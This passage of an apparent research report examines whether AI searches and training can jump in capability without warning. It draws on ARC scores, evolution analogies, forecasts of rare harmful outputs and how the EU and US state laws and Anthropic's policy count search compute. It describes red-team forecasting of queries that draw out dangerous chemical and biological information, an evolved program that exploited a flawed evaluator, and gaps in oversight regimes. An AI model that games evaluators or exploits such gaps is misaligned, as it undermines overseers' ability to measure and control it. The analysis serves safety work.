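| December | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | – |

The first two ARC scores come from ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark and its post on Claude Opus 5, and the third comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last comes from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which also gives 70.3 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Between March and September, the ECI rose by about 7 points, in line with its trend, while the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to well over half. The scores in the series are fully comparable only if the harness worked the same way throughout.

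Part of the steepness comes from using percentages. If the score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success were about 1 to 200 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled every month over both intervals, then grew by a little over a third a month until December. In odds, the rise was very fast but fairly even. Nobody could have projected that trend in March, though, because the only data point was a score of 0.5 percent on a new test.

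The harness mattered about as much as the model. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are more than jumps in the measurement, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning is a more capable system, and any developer can build one. But they came from changes to the surrounding software, which scaling laws for training don't cover.

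Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a comment for OpenAI's launch announcement. The article also reports criticism that the headline score depended on a harness specific to OpenAI. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Such revisions are unlikely to explain the difference between 0.5 and 62.7 percent, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences.

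Successive models in both series differ in data, methods and design as well as compute, so neither series is a scaling curve, and a leap between two models can't be attributed to compute alone.

### How far the smoothness reaches

When gradient-trained models are scaled up, loss generally falls smoothly, provided that the training method stays the same and fresh data does not run out. Averages over many tasks have improved smoothly enough to forecast a few months ahead, but a new training method more than doubled the slope of Epoch's index.

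An average score is an unreliable guide to single capabilities and can be a poor guide even to a whole field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject and found that Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Progress on useful work may also differ from progress on the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. A developer who knew the next model's loss and index score exactly would still have to test the model to find out whether it could do a particular dangerous task.

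## Does the evolution of human intelligence show a threshold in search?

Human intelligence is the product of a search. Mutation generates variants, survival and reproduction act as the score, and successful variants leave more copies. This search ran for about 4 billion years before the human and chimpanzee lines separated, roughly 6 million years ago. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have built rockets. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this comparison at length, and it is a standard argument for expecting sudden gains in AI.

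Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that a simple outer loop pushes whatever it shapes towards general competence. In a passage quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he says that "reality hits back" when a belief is wrong, because the belief leads to wrong predictions.

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the resulting jump a "sharp left turn". He compares general competence to a well that systems slide into, since they can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. Natural selection led humans into the well without foresight, and they then reached the Moon although they had never been selected for rocket engineering. He says the arrival of humans "sharply kinked" the curves for measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He does not mean that the system rewrites itself, because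 humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

Even if this is right, it is no reason to fear search more than gradient-based training, because Yudkowsky applies the argument to both. The history of life is also a single run, which may contain a jump but can't show whether a slightly smaller population would have failed. Six million years is short only by geological standards, since at 20 years per generation it allows 300,000 rounds of search.

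### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before anyone builds the powerful one. Comparing humans with chimpanzees seems to count against his argument, since chimpanzees are the slightly worse version of humans and achieved so little.

His answer, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or accumulating culture. A chimpanzee's success depends little on those abilities, so simple changes that would greatly improve them could go unused for a long time. Humans are better by a much smaller margin at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for. A developer who rewarded technological ability from the start would find the simple changes early and see steadier gains.

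The EQU experiment partly supports this reply, because its outcome depended heavily on what the researchers rewarded. But rewarding EQU alone failed, so selecting for the right ability may not help unless the score also rewards partial success.

In the discussion of *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a reader pointed out that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. Whether AI developers would overlook similar changes is an open question, though they sometimes do for a while. For example, the earlier trend in Epoch AI's index did not show how much models would gain from training to reason at length. The index then rose faster, but it did not jump.

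Christiano's reply applies best to a developer who measures the ability in question and works to improve it, and least well to an open-ended search like the one Clune proposed. There, as in evolution, an ability that nobody rewards could go unfound for a long time even if it were only a few simple changes away.

### Culture and discarded learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to culture. In most species, an animal passes on only its genes, and what it learned is lost when it dies, whereas humans also pass on some of what they learn.

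Pope estimates how much this matters by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second. Over a 20-year generation, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. If one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. By the same arithmetic, culture overtakes genetic evolution once people pass on about one part in a billion of what they learn, provided that one brain update is worth as much as one evolutionary update. A very small improvement in teaching could therefore have had a very large effect.

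*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second vast evolutionary search, which began once R for cultural replicators rose above 1. R is the average number of people each carrier passes an idea to. With R = 0.9, an idea that starts with one person reaches ten people on average before it dies out. With R = 1.1, the expected number of new carriers grows about 14,000-fold over 100 rounds of copying.

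This is a real threshold, similar to the one in the bit-string search with many parents, but it depends on how well the products of the search copy ideas from one another. More compute or a larger population would push a search across it only if they improved that copying.

Soares's own measures fit Pope's account well. Human brains had changed little for tens of thousands of years before a balloon first carried people in 1783, so the kink in altitude came from accumulated knowledge. Soares could answer that natural selection first had to find a brain capable of accumulating that knowledge. Pope thinks brains had been improving smoothly all along, but that this mattered little until culture could preserve what individuals learned.

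He sees no similar store of discarded learning for AI to draw on. To repeat the human leap for the same reason, a developer would have to give the inner loop about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, leave it unsupervised, and delete everything each learner had learned. Developers put most of their compute into one large training run. Even a well-known method with two loops used only 10 to 40 times as much compute in the inner loop as in the outer, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's compute.

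Pope's reply is strong against the analogy with ordinary training but weaker against a search over learning algorithms, Clune's second pillar, because such a search may start each learner from scratch and discard it after scoring. If the learners had long lifetimes, a way to pass on their knowledge could produce a leap in capability. A developer could avoid that leap by letting them share knowledge from the beginning, when they know little. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* observes that early humans couldn't arrange this, because nobody gains by sharing ideas until others listen, or by listening until others share.

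Steven Byrnes, who wrote both that essay and the 2025 review, thinks Pope has explained only part of the leap. Progress in science requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so Pope expects no repeat of the human transition. Byrnes replies that an AI that could also judge ideas and build on its own conclusions could go far beyond existing knowledge. In January 2025, he thought public models did not yet do this to any significant degree.

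Some searches in narrow fields, such as AlphaEvolve, now have all of these parts. AlphaEvolve's gains have mostly been small, which is evidence that combining the parts does not always produce a leap. But AlphaEvolve relies on an outside score, and Byrnes is more concerned with judgement in fields that have no such score, such as military strategy or running a business.

Pope allows that AI could still progress rapidly in other ways. AI systems could speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they could gather new training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human transition and easier to study in advance, since developers can experiment with early forms of both.

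### How much design a slow search can supply

In *Against evolution as an analogy*, Byrnes doubts that anyone will build general AI by letting an outer loop design an opaque mind from scratch, mainly because the process would be too slow. A person takes years to develop a common-sense understanding of the world, so he expects each test of an early learning algorithm to take at least weeks or months. Tests that slow would provide very little information about what to change.

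A search that keeps only the best of N candidates gains at most log₂ N bits of information from each round of selection. If a lab tested 1,000 learners in parallel every month, it would gain at most 10 bits a month, or 1,200 bits in ten years, which is enough to specify about 150 characters of text. By contrast, Byrnes notes that the outer loop for AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes of information.

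He argues more generally that automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run, and they rest on fairly simple principles, so people can write them by hand. A hand-written one should also run faster. For example, an automated search limited to matrix multiplication would have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than an ordinary sorting program.

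The estimate assumes that tests are slow and proposals are uninformed, and both assumptions can be wrong. AutoML-Zero tested its candidates on tiny tasks and rediscovered backpropagation, though an algorithm that does well on them may not lead to general intelligence. A language model can propose a whole page of sensible code at once, so selection only has to choose between designs. Such code would draw heavily on human knowledge and people could probably read it, which makes it less like evolution's products. But a readable design can still perform unexpectedly well.

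Byrnes says the weakest link in his argument is the possibility that an outer loop could build a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge and can also extend it without further training. He sees two obstacles. The more the system knows at the start, the less training rewards it for learning, and the outer and inner loops would each have to solve the problem of building up knowledge. Large language models already start with a great deal of knowledge, and they can learn from their prompts to some extent. The part of the analogy that his criticism weakens least may therefore apply to gradient-based training, where the outer loop gets far more information than natural selection did.

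### Earth is not a random sample

Every civilisation that asks how hard intelligence was to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how much this observer selection weakens the inference that intelligence is easy to evolve. In one possibility they consider, a smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level intelligence on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path exists, and only 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces human-level intelligence.

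Philosophers disagree about whether our existence favours either possibility:

- Under the **self-sampling assumption**, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. All such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however hard it was, so the bare fact tells us nothing.
- The **self-indication assumption** adds that existing is itself evidence for theories with more observers. If the two possibilities began as equally likely, the easy one becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one.

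Shulman and Bostrom note that people who follow the second rule must also become certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave that any chance. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to look at the details of evolutionary history.

Repeated evolution is useful evidence because observer selection guarantees only that each necessary step happened in our own ancestry, not that it also happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of apes. Evolving clever animals from simple nervous systems was therefore probably not extremely hard, unless the shared ancestor already had some rare feature that made it possible. This evidence does not cover human-level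 intelligence, which has no second example.

The timing of human evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence needed n "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing all n by time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete all n within a habitable period T, the share that finish by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 1.1 billion habitable years remaining. With seven hard steps, only about 21 percent of successful planets would have finished this early. With more steps, the share is lower.

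Under the same model, it is very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our line split from the chimpanzees'. If there were seven hard steps and the last was on the human line, the chance that any of the other six also occurred in that period is about 0.8 percent.

If the leap to human intelligence required a hard step, it was lucky, and the chance of such luck rises gradually with the size of the search. If it didn't, a search that had produced something like an ape could probably reach human level with comparatively little extra effort. That possibility is the most worrying part of the analogy, and observer selection doesn't rule it out. But there could still be many intermediate stages between ape and human level.

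### The compute needed to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the cost of rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on a computer:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time. Giving each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiply by ten to cover other animals.
2. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Detailed models take up to about 10¹⁰, and cruder models of whole groups of neurons might need only 1 to 10 per neuron.
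3. Compressing a billion years into one year multiplies the required speed by 10⁹.

They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lowest inputs give about 10³⁴, a thousand times their lower figure. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Another century of progress at the rate they describe, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, would multiply that by about 10¹⁵ and only just reach the bottom of their range.

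A developer could avoid much of evolution's waste, since natural selection also spent effort on immune systems and kept producing mutations that were reliably lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Converting their range to total operations over the year gives:

| Assumed saving | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
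| 10⁵-fold | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10¹⁰-fold | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10²⁵-fold | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

A computer that does a trillion operations a second would finish the smallest of these in half a minute, while the largest is beyond any foreseeable project. Estimates this far apart can't show whether a search of this kind is close to having enough compute.

They also leave out the compute needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be small if an abstract environment is enough or prohibitive if the environment has to be physically realistic. And they assume that one Earth's worth of evolution would usually succeed. If only one planet in a million produces human-level intelligence, a search that copied evolution would need about a million times as much compute for a reasonable chance of success.

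## What could warn developers before a search jumps?

A larger search could be unsafe even if a smaller one has found nothing, because failures only put an upper bound on the success rate. If each trial succeeds with probability p, N independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate after N failures. After a million failures, the bound is 3 in a million.

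At that rate, a run of ten million trials would average 30 successes and almost never fail. If the true rate were ten times lower, the ten-million-trial run would still succeed 95 percent of the time, while a run of a million trials would fail 74 percent of the time. A developer using this bound to show that a planned run has less than a 1 percent chance of success would need about 300 times as many failed trials as the planned run contains.

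The forecast therefore depends heavily on what the developer believed beforehand. After a million failures, someone who initially treated every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely would put the chance of at least one success in the next ten million trials at 91 percent. Someone who initially treated every power of ten from 10⁻²⁰ to 1 as equally likely would put it at about 8 percent.

The bound also fails if the search learns from its trials. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about programs that evolve test inputs to find flaws in other software, whose chance of finding one should rise as the search goes on. A developer can avoid this problem by counting each complete run as one trial. Fifty failed runs put the success rate below about 6 percent, but only for further runs of the same length.

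### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Scores contain more information than a list of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used scores to predict how a language model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output and converted it to a score, −ln(−ln p). In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

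Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries produces the harmful output once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 100. If p is the most dangerous query's probability of producing the output, this tenfold increase in queries has halved −ln p, which is the same as taking the square root of p. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will produce the output once in 10 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 3. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably not have seen the harmful output.

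The researchers tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In a broader test of the single worst query, 72 percent were that close, 34 percent were underestimates, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

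Jones and colleagues also used the method to choose whether a cheap or an expensive model should write the queries in a fixed-budget search for the most effective harmful query. Their forecasts picked the better model in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always picking the same model. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

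Later work has tried to make such forecasts more efficient or more reliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) starts from more efficient estimates of each query's risk. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* attributes the failures of earlier methods to statistical approximations that are inaccurate when there are few samples.

The same approach could predict the best of many candidates if they all came independently from the same source, but a search that learns keeps changing the source. Jones and colleagues did not test changes in the kind of query, adversaries who adapt, or increases of more than a factor of 1,000. The method also needs scores that vary, so it can't help if every incomplete candidate scores zero.

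### Ladders of smaller searches

Developers can also run searches at several small budgets and extrapolate to a large one. They don't need a separate search for each small budget if they log every score. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations for each combination. From the logged scores, they could calculate the expected best result for any smaller number of runs or iterations.

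Results at small budgets poorly predicted results at large ones. In planning data broadcasts, the EvoX strategy ranked last of the three with one run and first with forty. Extra iterations often stopped helping well before the 200th, while extra runs kept helping. The researchers say no one yet knows how to predict the best balance between runs and iterations without first trying many combinations.

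The largest jump came from the flaw in the transaction-scheduling evaluator. Two of the 40 runs of one strategy found a program that scheduled 1 of 100 transactions and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. A pilot of five runs drawn from those 40 would have missed both 76 percent of the time. The remaining scores would not have predicted a fourfold jump, because the other programs were solving a different problem.

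AutoML-Zero shows how little small searches can reveal about larger ones. None of its 100 runs with 10 processes succeeded, so the success rate at that size was probably below 3 percent. If each process had an independent chance of success, the rate with 1,000 processes could have been anywhere from zero to 95 percent, and it was 53 percent.

A ladder of runs at increasing budgets works better when the results follow a simple pattern. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) found such a pattern on three geometry tasks, relating a search's score to the number and length of its runs. But runs with identical settings differed widely, so a developer would need many repeats at each budget.

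### Counting discoveries along the way

Software testers face a similar problem when they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. *STADS* (2018) describes a test that had run for 24 hours without a crash but had found a new path through the program seconds earlier. It proposes estimating U, the probability that the next input will reveal a new path. Since a new vulnerability also counts as a discovery, U is an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal one.

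A standard estimate of U is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If a million inputs have produced 50 such paths, U is about 1 in 20,000, and the next new path should take about 20,000 inputs. For crashes alone, the 3/N bound is tighter, at 3 in a million. But U covers every kind of discovery that shows up as a new path, including kinds nobody thought to check for.

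An AI developer could similarly count new behaviours among a search's candidates. If new ones keep appearing, a long plateau in the best score is weak evidence that the search has run out of possibilities. But novelty doesn't mean something powerful is close, and it didn't predict the final results in the comparison of 15 language models.

Partial scores can be more informative if the developer knows which abilities lead to the one that matters, as the researchers did in the EQU experiment. A developer who doesn't know this can restart the search from saved candidates and see how often it succeeds, as Ferguson and Ofria did. Ten restarts from each candidate would usually be enough to distinguish a 20 percent chance of success from a 92 percent chance, so checking 100 candidates would take 1,000 extra runs.

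### Slower recovery from disturbance

In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues reviewed a possible warning sign that requires no knowledge of the steps. Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden shift, which researchers call critical slowing down. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a thesis that includes a version of the review, illustrates it with the equation

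dx/dt = γ(x − a)(x − b).

If b is larger than a, x settles at a, and a small disturbance dies away at the rate γ(b − a). With γ = 1 and a gap of 1 between a and b, the disturbance halves in 0.7 units of time. With a gap of 0.1, halving takes 7 units, and when the gap closes, the system no longer recovers.

Most real systems experience constant small shocks, so researchers can look for slowing down without deliberately disturbing them. If this system gets a random shock once per unit of time, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.1 raises the correlation between successive values from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance grows about fivefold because the effects of old shocks last longer and add up.

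This can warn of a shift only if the system's current state is becoming less stable. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) distinguishes that situation from *noise-induced tipping*, in which a large random fluctuation knocks the system out of a state that is still stable. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that such shifts may be impossible to predict. In simulations reported in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, a system that switched states because of large, constant noise gave no consistent warning.

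A search that needs a lucky hit to advance, like the Royal Staircase search on a plateau, resembles the chance-driven case in that nothing slows down as the discovery gets closer.

Results from ecology suggest caution even when theory predicts a warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that the usual warning signs can be absent in fairly simple models of populations about to collapse. Whether the signs appear depends on which part of the population the disturbances affect. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found the expected trends in temperature records from beehives. But the trends barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and a falling average temperature was a slightly better guide.

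A slowdown in how quickly copies of a new best candidate spread could reveal that a search is near the threshold for keeping its best candidates. In the bit-string search with 100 parents, the number of best strings doubles in about 7 rounds with 300 children, but takes about 60 rounds with 275, just above the threshold. By measuring this rate, a developer could learn that a small change in settings might greatly alter the result, but not what the search might find after crossing the threshold.

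### Stopping to test

Since a lucky hit may come without warning, developers also need to limit how long a search continues after one. They can set a budget in advance, stop when the search reaches it, and test the candidates before letting the search continue. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar approach for deployed models, in which developers update forecasts with real queries and use them to decide how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

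If the developer had no other information, the 3/N bound would determine how short the intervals must be. To keep the possible chance of success in each new block of trials below 1 percent, the developer could make the block at most about 1/300 as large as the search so far. Increasing the total tenfold would then take about 700 stops, or about 67 if the developer accepted a 10 percent chance per block.

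Longer intervals between tests may be acceptable if the search can do little harm in that time, but some searches change quickly. If researchers tested the soup of self-copying programs only every 100 epochs, they would usually find a takeover already complete.

The tests also need to cover more than the score that guides the search. A check that every transaction appears in the schedule would have exposed the scheduling exploit at once. Pelleriti and colleagues found that candidates can have unused potential, so developers should tune promising ones as part of the test. Developers should also start again from a small budget whenever they replace the language model that proposes candidates.

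### One average wait, two kinds of search

The 25-step chain from earlier, at 100 trials per step, takes an average of 2,500 trials, the same as a single hit with a 1-in-2,500 chance per trial. Suppose this time the developer can count the steps.

| Failed trials so far | Typical number of steps completed | Chance that the chain finishes in the next 500 trials | Chance of the single hit in the next 500 trials |
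|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | below 0.0001% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 56% | 18% |
| 2,400 | 24 | 99% | 18% |

A developer can predict the chain's success hundreds of trials ahead, but the single hit is no easier to predict after 2,400 trials than after 500. If the 3/N bound were applied to the chain after 2,400 failures, it would put the chance of success in the next 500 trials at 46 percent at most, when the true chance is 99 percent.

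To predict the jump, a developer needs to know how many steps the chain requires as well as how many are done. With 20 steps done, the average remaining wait is 500 trials if the chain has 25 steps but 2,000 if it has 40.

If the developer records only successes, the effect of a larger budget is easier to predict for the single hit than for the chain. About seven of 40 runs of 500 trials would find the single hit, and from those the developer could forecast a success rate of about 86 percent for a run of 5,000 trials. All 40 runs of the chain would almost certainly fail, although 5,000 trials would nearly always be enough to complete it. If the developer also logged the steps, the short runs would average five steps each, and the forecast for the chain would become more precise than the one for the single hit.

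### Warnings during gradient-based training

Ladders work much better for predicting the loss of a gradient-trained model than they have for searches. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports scaling laws, fitted to runs of up to 10²⁰ operations, that predicted the loss of larger runs to within 0.5 percent. The loss changes far more regularly than the order of strategies did in the evolutionary searches, but these laws predict only the loss, not particular abilities.

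For a known task, a developer can also track the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. A search over programs usually has no equivalent measure. If a language model proposes the candidates, a developer could calculate how likely the model is to write a particular program, but only after someone has written that program.

Testing is also cheaper in ordinary training, which changes one model over time, than in a search, which can produce thousands of different candidates. If a thorough test costs $100, testing ten saved copies of a model costs $1,000, and testing 5,000 candidates costs $500,000.

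Researchers have made some progress in predicting when sudden gains in training will come. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, a measure of how many directions a network's internal numbers are spread over, in networks that eventually grok. As the entropy approaches a critical value, the time left before the jump shrinks roughly predictably. On average, forecasts based on this pattern first came within 20 percent of the truth about 12,000 steps before the jump, or roughly half the training budget.

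That would be ample warning, but a developer watching the run could not have known that the forecast had become accurate. The formula explained only about 54 percent of the variation in the remaining time. The fit also included only runs that grokked, so it can't show how often the measure would give a false alarm.

Luck may limit such forecasts. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a network can get trapped in a low-accuracy state until noise in its training steps happens to push it out. The logarithm of the typical wait is then proportional to the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) divided by the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The evidence comes mainly from a simple linear model, with preliminary support from nonlinear networks. If this account is right, developers could change the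 typical wait by adjusting these settings, but predicting when a single training run will escape would be about as hard as predicting a lucky hit in a search.

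## Do company safety policies and laws take notice of search compute?

If a search can succeed without warning, it matters whether outsiders know that a large one is under way. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states decide which AI models to regulate mainly by the compute used to train them. A language-model search instead uses compute to run a finished model many times and test what it writes, and the product may be a program or an agent design.

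A developer could therefore get a much more capable system without adding to the training compute total, as happened on a small scale with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### What providers count in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers of such models have extra duties, including reporting serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

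In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explained how to add up the operations. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters, so it covers reinforcement learning. It also covers running a model to generate private training data, even data that the developer throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

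Generating 100 samples and keeping the best 10 is a small search, and the provider counts its compute only because the model then trains on the results. Suppose that training a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and a search with the finished model takes another 2 × 10²⁴. If the developer trains the model on the best programs from the search, the total passes 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. If the developer only uses the programs, the total most likely stays at 9 × 10²⁴. A search for a better agent program to put around the model is harder to classify, because it improves what the model can do without changing the model.

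The Commission also lists compute that providers may leave out, including:

- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- research that improves models only by teaching people something, such as a more efficient way to train
- the training of a parent model from which another model learns (distillation)
- the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers

The exclusion for lessons learnt by people matters most for architecture search. If engineers studied the results of a search like ASI-Arch's and used the best design in their next large model, they could leave the search's compute out of the total. But if AI agents put the best design straight into a training run, no person would have learnt the lesson, so the developer would seem to have to count that compute under the general rule. The Commission gives no example of this, though it notes that its list may change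 as the technology evolves.

A model below 10²⁵ operations is not necessarily exempt, because the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their size or the nature of their inputs and outputs. But the rules apply only to general-purpose models, which probably excludes a short evolved program. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that builds on someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A search that never changes the model's parameters would probably not count toward that third.

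### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, the September 2025 law that set the pattern for other states, applies to broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

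| Use of compute | EU guidelines (10²⁵) | California, New York and Illinois (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data, including rejected samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Evaluating a model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Running a finished model to search for programs | Counts if the model then trains on the results | Not mentioned |

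A developer might have to count a search under the state laws if a court treated a new agent program as a "material modification" of the model it uses. That reading seems strained, because the definition covers modifications the developer applies to the model, and an agent program only calls the model.

New York narrowed its law in 2026. The legislature removed a cost-based threshold and the coverage of models distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

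New York and Illinois do cover some searches through their rules on companies' internal use of frontier models. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from this use. The framework must include a review before a company uses such a model "extensively" in-house. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. A company that used its own frontier model to propose candidates in a huge search would probably have to consider the search under these provisions, however little compute it added to the training total. Illinois does not require the framework until January 2028.

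Several kinds of search would still escape:

- **Searches with a rented model.** A frontier developer is someone who trains a frontier model, so a company that only pays to use one is not covered.
- **Searches by smaller companies.** The internal-use duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The money that Recursive Superintelligence raised for its launch was investment, not revenue.
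- **Searches without a frontier model.** AutoML-Zero is an example.
- **Academic searches in New York.** The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. But those findings concern models, and they would not settle how to treat a dangerous agent program built around a model that was safe on its own.

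The number of covered models should grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More searches will then use a covered model, although the internal-use duties will apply only when a large developer runs the search.

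### Anthropic's triggers

A company can base its safety policy on what its systems do, without waiting for total compute to pass a threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks than earlier ones by sabotaging important work or automating research.

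Any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically belongs in this group. A search in which such a model proposed and tested thousands of learning algorithms without human help would probably qualify, however much compute it used. This criterion fits the concern about search better than any of the legal thresholds, although the policy does not define "large-scale".

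Anthropic also promises an extra analysis between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds. Neither condition mentions better scaffolding (the software around a model) or more compute used to run the model. If a search greatly improved an agent built on an existing model, Anthropic could decide that the model now posed a new risk, but the 30 days would start only when it made that decision. A two-week search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's could start and finish between two reports.

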